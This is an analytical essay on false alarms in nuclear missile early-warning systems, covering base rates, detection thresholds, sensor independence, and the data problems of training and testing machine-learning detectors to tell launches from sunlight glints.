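Suppose attacks happen *a* times a year on average. The system detects a fraction *d* of them, and it also produces *f* false alarms a year. Over N years it gives N × a × d real alarms and N × f false ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is the real alarms' share of the total, and N cancels out:

P(attack | alarm) = ad ÷ (ad + f)

This is Bayes' rule, written with yearly rates. For example, if there is one attack every 1,000 years and a system detects 99 percent of attacks, it detects 990 of the 1,000 attacks in a million years.

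- With one false alarm a year, a million false alarms accompany the 990 real ones, and an alarm is real about 0.1 percent of the time.
- With one false alarm a century there are 10,000 false alarms, and an alarm is real 9 percent of the time.
- With one every 10,000 years there are only 100, and an alarm is real 91 percent of the time.

Detecting every attack instead of 99 percent of them would add only ten real alarms in a million years, so it would hardly change these figures, which depend almost entirely on f.

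People often expect an alarm from an accurate system to be probably right, forgetting how rare the event is, according to *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), a paper about software that inspects structures for damage. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) gives an example from the search for extraterrestrial life. Suppose ten of a million radio signals are artificial, and an algorithm sorts signals with 99.9 percent accuracy. When it labels a signal artificial, the chance that it is right is only about 1 percent. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) describes counting cases, as in the million-year example, as a known remedy for this mistake.

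The rates have to refer to the same kind of alarm. Petrov thought a five-missile attack was far less likely than one with hundreds of missiles, so for him the relevant *a* was much smaller than the overall rate of attacks.

Detection probability matters more when the satellites detect nothing. If another part of the system reports an attack but the satellites record no launches, the odds of a real attack fall by a factor of about 100 if the satellites would detect 99 percent of attacks, and by a factor of ten if they would detect only 90 percent. According to Forden, the absence of a satellite detection was the deciding evidence in three of four serious false alarms.

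### Crises and the unknown base rate

An attack is more likely during a crisis, so the same alarm is more likely to be real. The table gives the chance that an alarm is real, assuming a 30-day crisis, as long as American forces stayed on raised alert over Cuba in 1962. It keeps the detection rate at 99 percent.

| Assumed chance of attack | One false alarm a year | One a century | One every 10,000 years |
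|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, one attack per 1,000 years | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
| Crisis, 1 in 1,000 over the 30 days | 1.2% | 55% | 99% |
| Crisis, 1 in 100 | 11% | 92% | 99.9% |
| Crisis, 1 in 10 | 55% | 99% | 99.99% |

If a detector gives one false alarm a century, an alarm is probably false in peacetime but probably true in a crisis, even though the sensor and the signal are the same. This reasoning is correct if the assumed chance of attack is right, but it leads leaders who overestimate the other side's hostility to mistake a reflection for a launch. Podvig (2025) writes that false alarms become significantly more dangerous in a crisis. The table assumes that they are no more common in a crisis, which may be optimistic when forces are moving and crews are tired.

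Nobody can measure the base rate of attacks. There has been no nuclear missile attack in the roughly 65 years since the first intercontinental missiles entered service. If such attacks happened once a century on average, the chance of seeing none in 65 years would still be about even. The record is also compatible with one attack in a million years. And the rate surely changes with politics, so even a long record might not apply to the present.

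Analysts have tried to estimate the probability of nuclear war in other ways. In *Reflections*, Scouras considers historical case studies, expert judgement, complex systems theory and probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of a disaster from the events that could lead to it. He concludes that none of them is enough by itself. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, sets out 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could start, and a full estimate would need a probability for each. Hellman, an engineer, aims only for an estimate accurate to within an order of magnitude, or a few orders of magnitude if necessary.

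A false alarm in one country can raise the base rate of real attacks on the other. If Russia launched because of a false alarm, the American system would be detecting a real attack. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) puts the yearly chance that either country would launch in this way at 2 percent on average, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 percent to 7 percent. If half of that average fell on each country, each would face a mistaken attack about once a century, ten times the peacetime rate of attack assumed above. If a detector gave one false alarm a century, about half of its alarms would then be real.

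I would not put much weight on that average, because some of its inputs are close to guesses. One input is the chance that leaders would launch after a false alarm serious enough to reach them. For calm periods, the estimate is based on one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. If every value was equally likely beforehand, one case without a launch gives an average chance of one in three. For a crisis, the model has no cases and treats every value from zero to one as equally likely.

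### Why accuracy in percent is a poor guide

A sensor that takes 36 million samples every ten seconds produces a coarser picture than DSP's, which has about 120 million squares, but it still makes about a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) decisions a year. If it judged 99.9999 percent of them correctly, it would make more than three mistakes a second.

A program that never reported anything would do better on this measure. Suppose there are 1,000 rocket launches a year and each is visible in 20 samples. The program would miss every launch but misjudge only 20,000 of 10¹⁴ samples, so its accuracy would be about 99.99999998 percent.

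Even a classifier applied only to the few candidates left after other tests needs a very low error rate. If it receives 1,000 harmless candidates a day and must produce no more than one false alarm a century, it can misclassify only about one in 36 million.

Software that detects intruders in computer networks also has to pick out rare attacks from a large amount of harmless activity, so it needs a very low false-alarm rate to be useful, as Stefan Axelsson pointed out in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that machine-learning detectors had barely improved on older methods. Most still flagged around one harmless event in 100, and a rare exception flagged one in 1,000. Newer detectors may be better, and network traffic differs from rocket plumes, but a rate of one in 1,000 would mean a false launch report every day in the example above.

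The useful figures are therefore the detection probability and the number of false alarms a year. "False alarm" also has to be defined, because it can mean a bright square, a track, a crew's report or an alert to national leaders, and the rates of these can differ by many orders of magnitude.

### Detection against false alarms

The table shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed missiles for DSP's 120 million squares, assuming the same bell-curve noise as the earlier threshold example. The threshold and the missiles' brightness are in units of σ, the typical fluctuation of the background. The last two columns give the chance of detecting a missile in a single sweep.

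| Threshold | Average time between false detections | Missile 7σ above background | Missile 9σ above background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5σ | 0.3 seconds | 98% | 99.997% |
| 6σ | 85 seconds | 84% | 99.9% |
| 7σ | 18 hours | 50% | 98% |
| 8σ | 4 years | 16% | 84% |
| 9σ | 23,000 years | 2% | 50% |

The receiver operating characteristic is a curve that plots a system's detection rate against its false alarm rate for every threshold. Changing the threshold moves the system along the curve. A more sensitive sensor, for which the same missile stands 9σ above the background instead of 7σ, gives a better curve, with a higher detection rate at each false alarm rate.

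The figure of 23,000 years in the last row is an artefact of assuming a bell curve. If a very bright glint appears once a decade, the system gets at least one false detection a decade at every threshold in the table. Once such glints cause nearly all the remaining false detections, raising the threshold further makes the system miss more missiles and prevents almost no false detections.

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out in 1933 how to get the most detection for a given false-alarm rate. The designer first decides how many false alarms are tolerable. For each possible signal, the designer then calculates the likelihood ratio:

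L = P(signal | launch) ÷ P(signal | no launch)

The system reports a launch when L exceeds a threshold, which is set so that false alarms occur at the highest tolerable rate. No other rule with the same false-alarm rate detects more launches. The patented missile-detection method *Background adaptive target detection and tracking with multiple observation and processing stages* uses an adaptive threshold for a similar purpose.

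The Neyman-Pearson rule is attractive here because it doesn't require a base rate for attacks. But it does require the probability of each signal, however rare, when there is no launch. For a bright moving glint, that probability is tiny and poorly known, so the likelihood ratio is least reliable for the signals that matter most, those that resemble a launch.

### What the two errors cost

Someone still has to decide how many false alarms are tolerable, and that depends on what each error costs. Suppose a false alarm costs F and a missed attack costs M. If the chance of an attack, given everything known, is *p*, then acting on the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and ignoring it has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when:

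p ÷ (1 − p) > F ÷ M

If missing an attack and acting on a false alarm are equally bad, acting makes sense when the probability of a real attack is above 50 percent. If missing an attack is 100 times worse, as it might be for troops deciding whether to take shelter, 1 percent is enough. If acting on a false alarm is 100 times worse, the probability has to exceed 99 percent.

If attacks occur on average once per 1,000 years, the last case requires fewer than about one false alarm every 100,000 years. In a 30-day crisis with a 1 percent chance of attack, the limit is about one every 800 years. These figures apply to an irreversible action taken on the alarm alone. The required p is even higher for a government prepared to wait for detonations before retaliating.

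Cheap and reversible actions can have a much lower threshold. American procedure uses a series of conferences, each with more senior people than the last. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives NORAD's counts for 1977 to 1983, which add up as follows:

| Conference | Number in seven years |
|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | 17,796 |
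| Missile display conference on a possible threat | 999 |
| Threat assessment conference | 6 |
| Missile attack conference, which brings in the president | None known |

A sensor that causes a needless conference among duty officers every few days is a nuisance but not a danger, provided the later steps work. The number of conferences on possible threats rose from 43 in 1977 to 255 in 1983. Marsh attributes the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and revised criteria for calling a conference, so the increase doesn't show that the system was getting less reliable.

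Analysts must also choose when to warn. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models an intelligence analyst who updates the probability of an attack as signals arrive and decides when to alert a superior, using the days before Pearl Harbor as its example. In missile warning, each minute spent waiting for another signal uses up one of the twelve minutes the president has to decide.

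### Two sensors and shared causes

Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each produce one false alarm a year, at random and independently. For a satellite alarm, a coincidence within ten minutes means a radar alarm somewhere in a 20-minute window, from ten minutes before to ten minutes after. Twenty minutes is about 0.000038 of a year, so:

coincidences per year = 1 × 1 × 0.000038, or about one in 26,000 years

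If an attack happens once every 1,000 years and each of two sensors detects 99 percent of attacks, an alarm from both would be real about 96 percent of the time. An alarm from two mediocre sensors together is therefore more likely to be real than one from a single sensor that gives a false alarm once every 10,000 years.

Now suppose that 1 percent of the alarms have a cause that affects both systems, such as a fault in shared software. Double false alarms then happen about once a century, and a double alarm is real only 9 percent of the time. If each sensor made a tenth as many random errors of its own, independent coincidences would be 100 times rarer, but double false alarms from shared causes would be just as frequent.

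Marsh did a similar calculation for the American system. Assuming one false alarm a year from all sensors combined, she found that a second would follow within 27 minutes once in 19,467 years. The 27-minute limit leaves three minutes of overlap for carrying out a launch order during a 30-minute missile flight. For submarine missiles, the limit is nine minutes, and the same method gives about 58,000 years. If the United States launched on a warning from only one type of sensor, her lower bound on the average wait for an accidental war was one year. The difference comes entirely from assuming that false alarms are independent. Her false alarm rate is also approximate, because she divides six threat assessment conferences by six years although her table covers seven.

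Wallace, Crissey and Sennott's *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986) drew a far more alarming conclusion from NORAD's data: under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50 percent of the time during a lengthy crisis. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a false alarm. Marsh criticised earlier work by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat, and for assuming that retaliation would be automatic if crews failed to resolve an alarm in time.

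That approach produces such high numbers because a small chance that any one alarm lasts too long adds up over many alarms. Barrett and colleagues, drawing on the same line of work, assume that crews take 3.5 minutes on average to resolve such an alarm, with times that follow an exponential distribution. About 1.4 percent of alarms would then last longer than 15 minutes, and 5.7 percent longer than ten. At the 1983 rate, a 30-day crisis would include about 21 conferences. The chance that at least one would outlast the time leaders have to decide is about 25 percent if they have 15 minutes and about 70 percent if they have ten.

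An unresolved conference is still far from a launch, so Marsh's objection seems right for peacetime, but it is weaker for a crisis. According to Bruce Blair's account, quoted in Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* (2013), NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment of an attack. In a tense crisis, strategic intelligence could already be positive, so a single false alarm from the satellites or radars would be enough to reach that assessment.

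This is a bad way to combine evidence. Intelligence that war is likely should raise the base rate, but it doesn't confirm that a particular spot of light is a missile. With a 1 percent chance of attack during the crisis and one false alarm a year, the earlier table gives an 11 percent chance that an alarm is real, which is too low to count as high confidence.

Blair also reported that in a crisis NORAD would treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as evidence of an attack, because saboteurs might have caused it. Sabotage is a reasonable worry, but sensors also fail for ordinary reasons. According to sources that Barrett and colleagues cite, Soviet and Russian forces could likewise send a "missile attack" signal on radar data alone, though with somewhat stricter criteria. If these accounts are accurate, both countries relied less on two independent sensors when a mistake would be most dangerous.

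### Proving that false alarms are rare

If false alarms happen at a constant rate of f a year, the chance of having none in T years is e^(−fT). This falls to about 5 percent when fT equals 3. After T years without a false alarm, an evaluator can therefore say with 95 percent confidence only that:

f < 3 ÷ T

Fifty years without a false alarm would show that the false-alarm rate is below one in about 17 years. If one attack occurs every 1,000 years, the chance that an alarm is real could still be as low as 1.6 percent. Showing that the rate is below one a century would take 300 years without a false alarm, and showing that it is below one every 10,000 years would take 30,000. If a single false alarm occurs during a test lasting T years, the upper bound on the annual rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ T.

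Running several satellites at once doesn't solve this problem. Ten satellites operating for 30 years provide 300 satellite-years of data, which can show that each has fewer than one false alarm a century. But leaders receive alarms from all ten, so the whole system could still have up to one a decade, the same bound that 30 years of testing gives directly. Engineers also change the software and replace the satellites, and each change makes the earlier data less relevant. Testing a machine-learning model that is retrained every year would start almost from the beginning each time.

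The detection probability is much easier to test, because rockets are launched often. If a system detects about 300 launches without a miss, that shows with 95 percent confidence that it detects at least 99 percent of similar launches. According to The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 2)*, the DSP satellites had detected 1,014 launches by the end of June 1973. These were peacetime launches, however, and a system that reliably detects single rockets might perform differently in a mass attack.

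Independence between satellite and radar false alarms is as hard to prove as a low false-alarm rate. To show that fewer than 1 percent of a satellite's false alarms also appear on radar, an evaluator would need about 300 false alarms with no radar match, which would take about 300 years at one false alarm a year.

Component tests can help, because parts fail more often than whole systems and engineers can test many copies. If tests show that a chip corrupts a message once in 1,000 years, and that an independent check misses one corrupted message in 1,000, a corrupted message should get through once every million years. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, so shared causes remain a problem. Probabilistic risk assessment combines component figures in this way to estimate the risk for the whole system. Hellman notes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that the nuclear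 power and spaceflight industries have adopted it, but he sees significant challenges in applying it to nuclear deterrence. Barrett and colleagues warn that their model may underestimate the overall risk because it leaves out many possible failures.

A simulation can run through thousands of years of sun positions, cloud patterns and satellite orbits in a few days. This makes it useful for finding mistakes and comparing two designs under the same conditions. It can also cover combinations that a short test would miss, such as a glint possible only for a few days each year. But it can count only the false alarms that its designers knew how to represent, so a simulation that left out the moon would not have predicted the radar alarm at Thule.

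That limit matters even if the simulation is probably complete. Suppose it gives one false alarm in a million years, and there is a 1 percent chance that it leaves out something that causes a false alarm every ten years. The expected rate is then about 0.01 × 0.1, or one false alarm in 1,000 years. Running the simulation longer would not reduce that figure. Engineers would have to find the missing cause, or become more certain that there isn't one.

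## What data can a machine-learning detector be trained and tested on?

A country with warning satellites can train a detector on recordings of thousands of real rockets. It has no recordings of a nuclear attack, and probably few of sunlight glinting off clouds over the missile fields it watches.

In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input, here perhaps a short sequence of infrared images, with a label such as "launch" or "no launch." The software, called a model, calculates a probability for each label. A formula called the loss gives a penalty that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the total penalty. Engineers then test the model on labelled examples kept out of training, which shows how it performs only on cases like those.

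### Recordings of real rockets

Russia's defence ministry claims that its forces detected more than 1,300 ballistic missiles and space rockets in 2025 by 4 October, according to www1.ru (2025), a Russian news site. This total includes Russia's own launches and may include radar detections. Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* counts 329 attempts to reach orbit in all of 2025, so roughly 1,000 of the Russian detections were probably missiles. In Futurism's *Tracking Missiles*, a vice president of Lockheed Martin, which makes American warning satellites, also says that more than 1,000 ballistic missiles are launched worldwide each year. Grim's *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (2025) reports that American crews tracked "thousands" of them in the two years to July 2025.

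Tests of intercontinental missiles are the closest match to a nuclear attack, but they are a small part of these totals and usually involve one missile from a known test site. Public counts of suborbital flights don't list them separately. According to Jonathan's Space Pages, known suborbital launches peaked at 1,123 in 1970, and the Soviet Union alone made 641 in 1976. Not all of these were missile tests, but the best years for collecting examples were probably half a century ago. The DSP satellites of that time sent down only a small part of what they recorded.

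Space launches are common, and they are easy to label because operators announce them. Aviation Week's *Global Orbital Launch Rate Jumped 25% In 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 total was 25 percent above the 2024 record. Of the 329 attempts in 2025, however, 165 were flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9. A model trained on all of them would get half its examples from a single kerosene-fuelled rocket that flies from a few sites in Florida and California.

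Most recent recordings of many real missiles in flight together come from regional wars, although militaries have also fired salvos in peacetime exercises. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, along with cruise missiles and drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*. It fired 200 more that October, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Even Better’* called the largest ballistic missile attack in history. JINSA (2025), an American research group, describes waves of more than 30 missiles at the start of the June 2025 war. In the 2026 war, Iran had reportedly launched more than 500 by the fourth day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. None of the wars between 2022 and 2026, including the one in Ukraine, involved an intercontinental attack.

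These barrages can test whether software keeps up with many tracks at once, but regional missiles are smaller and burn for less time than intercontinental ones, and China or Russia could fire far more missiles. Missiles launched close together, for example from one submarine, can also merge into a single spot on the sensor. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) treats separating such spots as a different problem from detecting them, with its own methods. A mass attack might also begin with explosions or jamming that degrade the sensors, and peacetime recordings contain neither.

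Outsiders can label some regional launches from public reports. FDD's Long War Journal (2026) lists Iranian missile strikes since January 2024 by date, missile type and quantity. Training a detector would also require each launch's location and its time to within a few seconds.

Engine tests on the ground let engineers measure a plume's spectrum at close range, with the fuel and thrust known exactly. Satellite recordings of these tests are a poor substitute for recordings of a launch, because the engine doesn't move and stays under the densest air. They may be more useful as negative examples, since a detector should not report every hot exhaust plume as a launch.

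### Simulated plumes

Engineers can fill gaps in the data with simulation. They calculate the temperature and composition of the exhaust at each altitude, work out how much light it emits in the sensor's band, and subtract what the air absorbs. They then add the sensor's blur and noise and insert the result into a recorded background. This can produce any number of simulated launches, including those of a mass attack.

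Many researchers who look for methane leaks from space similarly simulate gas plumes and superimpose them on real satellite images, according to *Machine Learning for Methane Detection and Quantification from Space* (2024). The paper found only three openly available data sets for outlining plumes. *Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing* (2026) had 27 satellite scenes with manually checked plumes, and supplemented them with simulations and images from an aircraft. Methane researchers can send someone to check a suspected leak, whereas developers of missile detectors have no real mass attack to compare with their simulations.

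The physics in a simulated plume can be wrong, and outsiders have few measurements of real plumes to check the simulation against. Militaries have better data on missiles they have watched, but not on missiles that an adversary has never flown.

The insertion can also leave traces. If every inserted plume has slightly sharper edges than the background, a model can score well by detecting sharp edges. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection*, try to avoid this by matching the average brightness of images from different sensors and then blending each target smoothly into a similar patch of background. They report that the resulting images are hard to distinguish from real ones, but software may pick up differences that people miss. Inserting simulated glints and other harmless sources in the same way would help, because the traces would then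 appear in both launch and non-launch examples.

Researchers disagree about how much the use of synthetic images matters. *Deep learning based infrared small object segmentation* (2025) notes that models usually do much worse on the first public data set, which has many synthetic images with illogical labels, than on real images. Models score about as well on a later synthetic set, NUDT-SIRST, as on real images, and the review concludes that the synthetic and real images can be treated as coming from the same distribution. Similar scores don't establish this, because two sets can be equally difficult for different reasons. Training on the synthetic images and testing on real ones would be a better check.

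### Ordinary background is plentiful, but glints are rare

Negative examples are plentiful because nearly everything a warning satellite records is ordinary background. But a model quickly learns to reject dark ocean, so more examples of it add little.

Hard negatives are harmless examples that resemble launches. CSIS reports that SBIRS records thousands of infrared events a year that are unrelated to missiles, including explosions, fires and plane crashes. Grim puts the total number of infrared events over two years at "tens of thousands." The non-missile events are good hard negatives for a model that must tell a launch from another source of heat, but they are not examples of sunlight reflections.

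Glints are much harder to collect over a particular place. Suppose a geostationary satellite watches one patch of cloud, and a glint fades once the view is two degrees from the mirror direction. The sun must then be inside a circle of sky four degrees across, which it crosses in at most 16 minutes. Around the equinoxes, the sun's daily path shifts by about 0.4 degrees a day, so it crosses the circle on about ten successive days. This happens twice a year, as the sun moves north and again as it moves south, for a total of about four hours. Even then, the patch produces a glint only if it contains level ice crystals.

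Engineers can collect more glints by looking elsewhere, since the mirror condition holds somewhere on the Earth's disk for most of the day. But a model trained on tropical glints under a high sun may not work for one near the edge of the disk, where the light is low and crosses much more air. The recent wars don't help much either, because a satellite well placed to record Iranian launches will have almost no glints from the same area. A geostationary satellite more than about 23 degrees above the horizon can't record a glint from level crystals anywhere over Iran, because of the same geometry that protects American satellites watching Russia.

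Russia may have the best data. According to Forden and colleagues, by 2000 it had gained more than 15 years' experience since the 1983 alarm and had an "enviable database of natural phenomena."

### Keeping the test separate from the training

The simplest way to make a test set, shuffling all the images and setting aside a fifth of them, gives misleadingly good results with satellite images because consecutive scans are nearly identical. A 16-minute glint appears in about 96 DSP scans, of which about 77 go into the training set and 19 into the test set. Each test image has a 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent, chance that at least one of its immediate neighbours is in the training set. The model can therefore pass by recognising a cloud from its training images, so the test doesn't show how it would handle a new one.

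All images of one event therefore have to go in the same set, whether training or test. The number of events also limits what the test can prove, because 10,000 images of 100 glints are closer to 100 examples than to 10,000. If the model correctly rejects all 100 glints, its true error rate could still be about 3 percent, for the same reason that T years without a false alarm only show a rate below 3/T per year.

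Separating events isn't enough if the detector will have to work in conditions it has never met. Engineers can test for that by keeping whole groups out of training:

- **Seasons.** The sun follows almost the same path on the same date every year, so holding out September 2025 does little if training includes September 2024. The sun is also at nearly the same height in mid-March as in late September. A test of autumn glints should exclude the matching weeks of spring from training too.
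- **Regions.** A model may learn the coastlines, snow cover and usual clouds around the launch sites in its training data instead of what a launch looks like.
- **Sensors.** Different sensors record the same scene with different noise, brightness and detail. Lu and colleagues found that when they trained five networks on images from mixed sources instead of a single data set, four of them gave more false alarms on that set's own test images.
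- **Missile types.** Testing on a type that the model has never met is the nearest available substitute for a new enemy missile.

*Towards Operational Automated Greenhouse Gas Plume Detection and Delineation* (2025) uses this approach for gas leaks, reserving entire aircraft campaigns for testing. *Na-IRSTD* (2026) partly uses it, training on one infrared data set and testing on 294 difficult images, 193 of which come from two other sets.

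Holding out groups of data for testing leaves fewer of the already scarce examples for training. If engineers hold out a season, a region, a sensor and a missile type together, very few launches may belong to all four groups. Engineers may also want to retrain the final model on all the data, including what they held out, but they would then deploy a version that nobody has tested.

### Class imbalance

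Class imbalance means one label is far rarer than the other in the data. Suppose a training set has a million image sequences, 100 of which contain a launch. Model A always outputs "no launch." Model B detects 95 of the launches and gives 200 false alarms.

| | Launches missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 0 | 99.99% |
| Model B | 5 | 200 | 99.98% |

Model A is more accurate but useless. The imbalance also affects training. The usual loss, cross-entropy, adds a penalty of −ln(p) for each sequence, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label. Suppose the model gives "no launch" a probability of 99 percent for every background sequence, and "launch" only 10 percent for every real launch. Each background sequence then adds about 0.01 to the loss, and each launch adds 2.3. The background totals about 10,000 and the launches 230, so training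 mostly makes the model more confident about background it already classifies correctly.

Engineers can reweight the loss by multiplying the penalty for errors on launches, here perhaps by 9,999, so that the two classes count equally. They can get a similar effect by resampling, which means either repeating the launches in the training data or discarding most of the background. Repeating 100 launches thousands of times makes the model more likely to memorise them, and discarding all but 100 background sequences would probably remove every glint.

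Focal loss reduces the penalty for easy examples by multiplying it by (1 − p)^γ. With γ = 2, the total penalty here falls from about 10,000 to 1 for the background and from 230 to 187 for the launches. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *EFLNet* that focal loss also reduces the penalty for difficult examples, as it does for the launches. Their version raises the penalty for examples that the model gives a probability of 50 percent or less.

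### What the remedies do to the probabilities

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If such a model assigns a 1 percent chance of a launch to many spots, about one in 100 of them will be a launch. Methods for correcting class imbalance usually make calibration worse.

Multiplying the weight of launches by w also multiplies the model's odds of a launch by w. A spot with a 1 percent chance of being a launch has odds of 1 to 99. With w = 9,999, the model gives odds of 101 to 1, or 99 percent. Engineers can correct this by dividing the model's odds by w.

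Focal loss pushes probabilities towards 50 percent. With γ = 2, a model minimizes its average penalty by giving a probability of about 15 percent to a spot that is a launch 1 percent of the time, and about 85 percent to one that is a launch 99 percent of the time. The distortion follows a known curve, so engineers can reverse it if the model has learned its task well.

Adding hard negatives is more difficult to correct for, because it changes the probabilities for some signals and not others. Suppose the natural record contains 100 bright, moving spots of a certain kind, 90 from launches and 10 from glints. A new spot of that kind has a 90 percent chance of being a launch. If engineers add 1,000 specially collected glints that look the same, the training data contain 90 launches and 1,010 glints, and the model's estimate falls to 8 percent. It would then reject many real launches.

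The engineers could reduce the weight of the added glints to match how often glints occur in nature, but that frequency is poorly known. The engineers could also recalibrate the model on a separate set of recordings with the natural mixture, but such a set would contain very few glints. Hard negatives are still worth collecting, because without them the model may never learn what distinguishes a glint from a plume, but its probabilities for glint-like signals are less trustworthy than those for ordinary cloud.

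### What outsiders can download

Bouwmans and colleagues list 32 open data sets for finding small targets in infrared images. *TIRAuxCloud* (Apostolakis, Botsos and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer set for finding clouds. The table gives a selection.

| Data set | Size | What it contains | Real or synthetic | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRDST | 142,727 frames | Aircraft | 40,650 frames real, the rest simulated | Outlines, boxes and centre points |
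| IRSatVideo-LEO | 91,021 frames in 200 sequences | Aircraft and missiles, as viewed from low orbit | Partly simulated, including the targets and their motion | Known from the simulation |
| NUDT-SIRST | 1,327 images | Ships, aircraft and drones | Synthetic images with real backgrounds | Outlines |
| MWIRSTD | 1,053 images from 14 videos | Rockets, debris and vehicles | Real | Three classes of object |
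| IRSTD-1K | 1,000 images | Drones, animals, boats and vehicles | Real | Outlines |
| TIRAuxCloud | 28,625 image patches | Clouds by day and night | Real | 2,563 patches by hand, the rest automatic |

These datasets are less varied than you would expect from their sizes. The real frames in IRDST come from only 85 scenes, with about 480 frames per scene. MWIRSTD is one of the few datasets with real rockets, but it has only 14 videos, and the rockets appear against terrestrial backgrounds rather than as seen from orbit.

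Most of the labels mark only which pixels belong to a target. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Single-Point Supervised High-Resolution Dynamic Network for Infrared Small Target Detection*, point out that the targets cover between one and about 80 pixels and have blurred edges, so accurate outlines are hard to draw. They train with a single marked point per target instead. A point would be enough to mark the location for missile warning, but the label would also have to record whether the spot was a launch, a fire or a reflection, because a warning crew has to tell these apart.

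TIRAuxCloud covers ordinary cloud much better. Its main part is 21,058 patches from the American Landsat satellites, covering locations around the world and all 12 months. An existing algorithm labelled these patches, with a reported accuracy of up to 96 percent, so a model trained on them may learn the algorithm's mistakes. Another 5,004 patches show clouds at night, but they come from only 12 satellite scenes, one for each month.

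The set is unlikely to contain any mirror-like glints from level ice crystals. Landsat points almost straight down in mid-morning, when the sun is at least about 20 degrees from the vertical, so its view is always well outside the narrow reflected beam. DSCOVR's public record of glints fills part of this gap, but it lacks the infrared bands that warning satellites use.

Fire satellites also provide many observations of real heat sources. *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites* (Pearl, Warner and Lee, 2026) describes how NASA's public fire service receives detections from an infrared instrument on weather satellites. An algorithm produces these labels too. Fire researchers favour wavelengths that water vapour absorbs only weakly, such as 1.6 and 2.0 micrometres, so their images show the bright lower atmosphere that warning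 satellites filter out. FireSat, a planned network of 50 satellites, would compare each new image with the previous 1,000 of the same place. A warning system might use a similar history to learn where and when clouds usually flash.

NASA also publishes a list of meteors that US government sensors have detected, with the time, place and estimated energy of many of them. Someone who had the satellite recordings could use these dates to find hard negatives, but the list contains no infrared images to train on.

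### Secrecy and outside checks

The best data sets are probably in military archives. According to CSIS, the US National Air and Space Intelligence Center keeps a catalogue of the infrared and electromagnetic signatures of aircraft and missiles. For security reasons, Air & Space Forces Magazine withheld some details of how crews handled the Iranian barrages. Publishing the military data would help an adversary work out what the sensors can detect, and perhaps design a launch that the model would reject.

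Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether a military's test set includes glints, or whether near-copies of its test images were in the training data. Good results on open data don't prove that a detector works on military data, because the sensor, targets and clutter differ. Poor results are more informative, because if a method fails on public images of real clouds, anyone claiming that it works on secret ones would need strong evidence.

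An independent group with security clearance could keep a sealed test set and give developers only a score. The group would have to limit the number of attempts, because a flawed model can get a perfect score by chance. A model that mistakes 3 percent of glints for launches has about a 5 percent chance of rejecting all 100 glints in a test. If developers submit 20 versions with that error rate, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 62 percent.

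## How well do machine-learning detectors tell rare events from reflections, and where do they fail?

No government appears to have published a test of a machine-learning detector on strategic warning data. The nearest evidence comes from civilian software that detects meteors, fires, gas leaks and flashes in the night sky, and from research on small targets in infrared images. Reflected sunlight is known to cause false detections in several of these fields.

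*A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) calculates only whether a missile plume stands out from the sensor's own noise. It assumes a plume of 10 million watts per steradian and finds a signal 780,000 times the noise at geostationary distance, so detection is practically certain. On the same assumptions, a square kilometre of ordinary sunlit cloud, at roughly 240,000 watts per steradian, would produce a signal nearly 19,000 times the noise. The sensor would still detect the cloud even if the air absorbed 99 percent of its light. The calculation doesn't cover the harder problem of telling the plume from the cloud.

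### From an infrared image to a detection

Most networks that search images for small targets are convolutional, which means they slide small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each number in the filter by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds the results. A simple filter might have 8 in the centre and −1 in the eight squares around it. On a one-pixel spot of brightness 9 against a background of 1, it gives 8 × 9 − 8 × 1 = 64. Inside a uniform cloud of brightness 9, it gives 0. Training sets the numbers in many such filters, and later layers of the network combine the results of earlier ones.

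A glint with the same size and brightness as the plume also gives 64. If the two look the same in a single image, extra layers can separate them only by using what surrounds them.

Networks usually shrink the image between layers to take in a wider area, which can erase a tiny target. If each step averages blocks of four pixels, a one-pixel spot of brightness 9 on a background of 1 falls to 3, then 1.5, then about 1.1. Yang and colleagues say this loss is one reason networks do worse on small infrared targets than on ordinary objects.

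A detector often produces a second image in which every pixel has a score between 0 and 1. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers usually turn these scores into detections and check them. The software keeps the pixels that score above 0.5, joins neighbouring ones into a single target, and counts the target as correct if its centre is less than three pixels from the centre of a real target.

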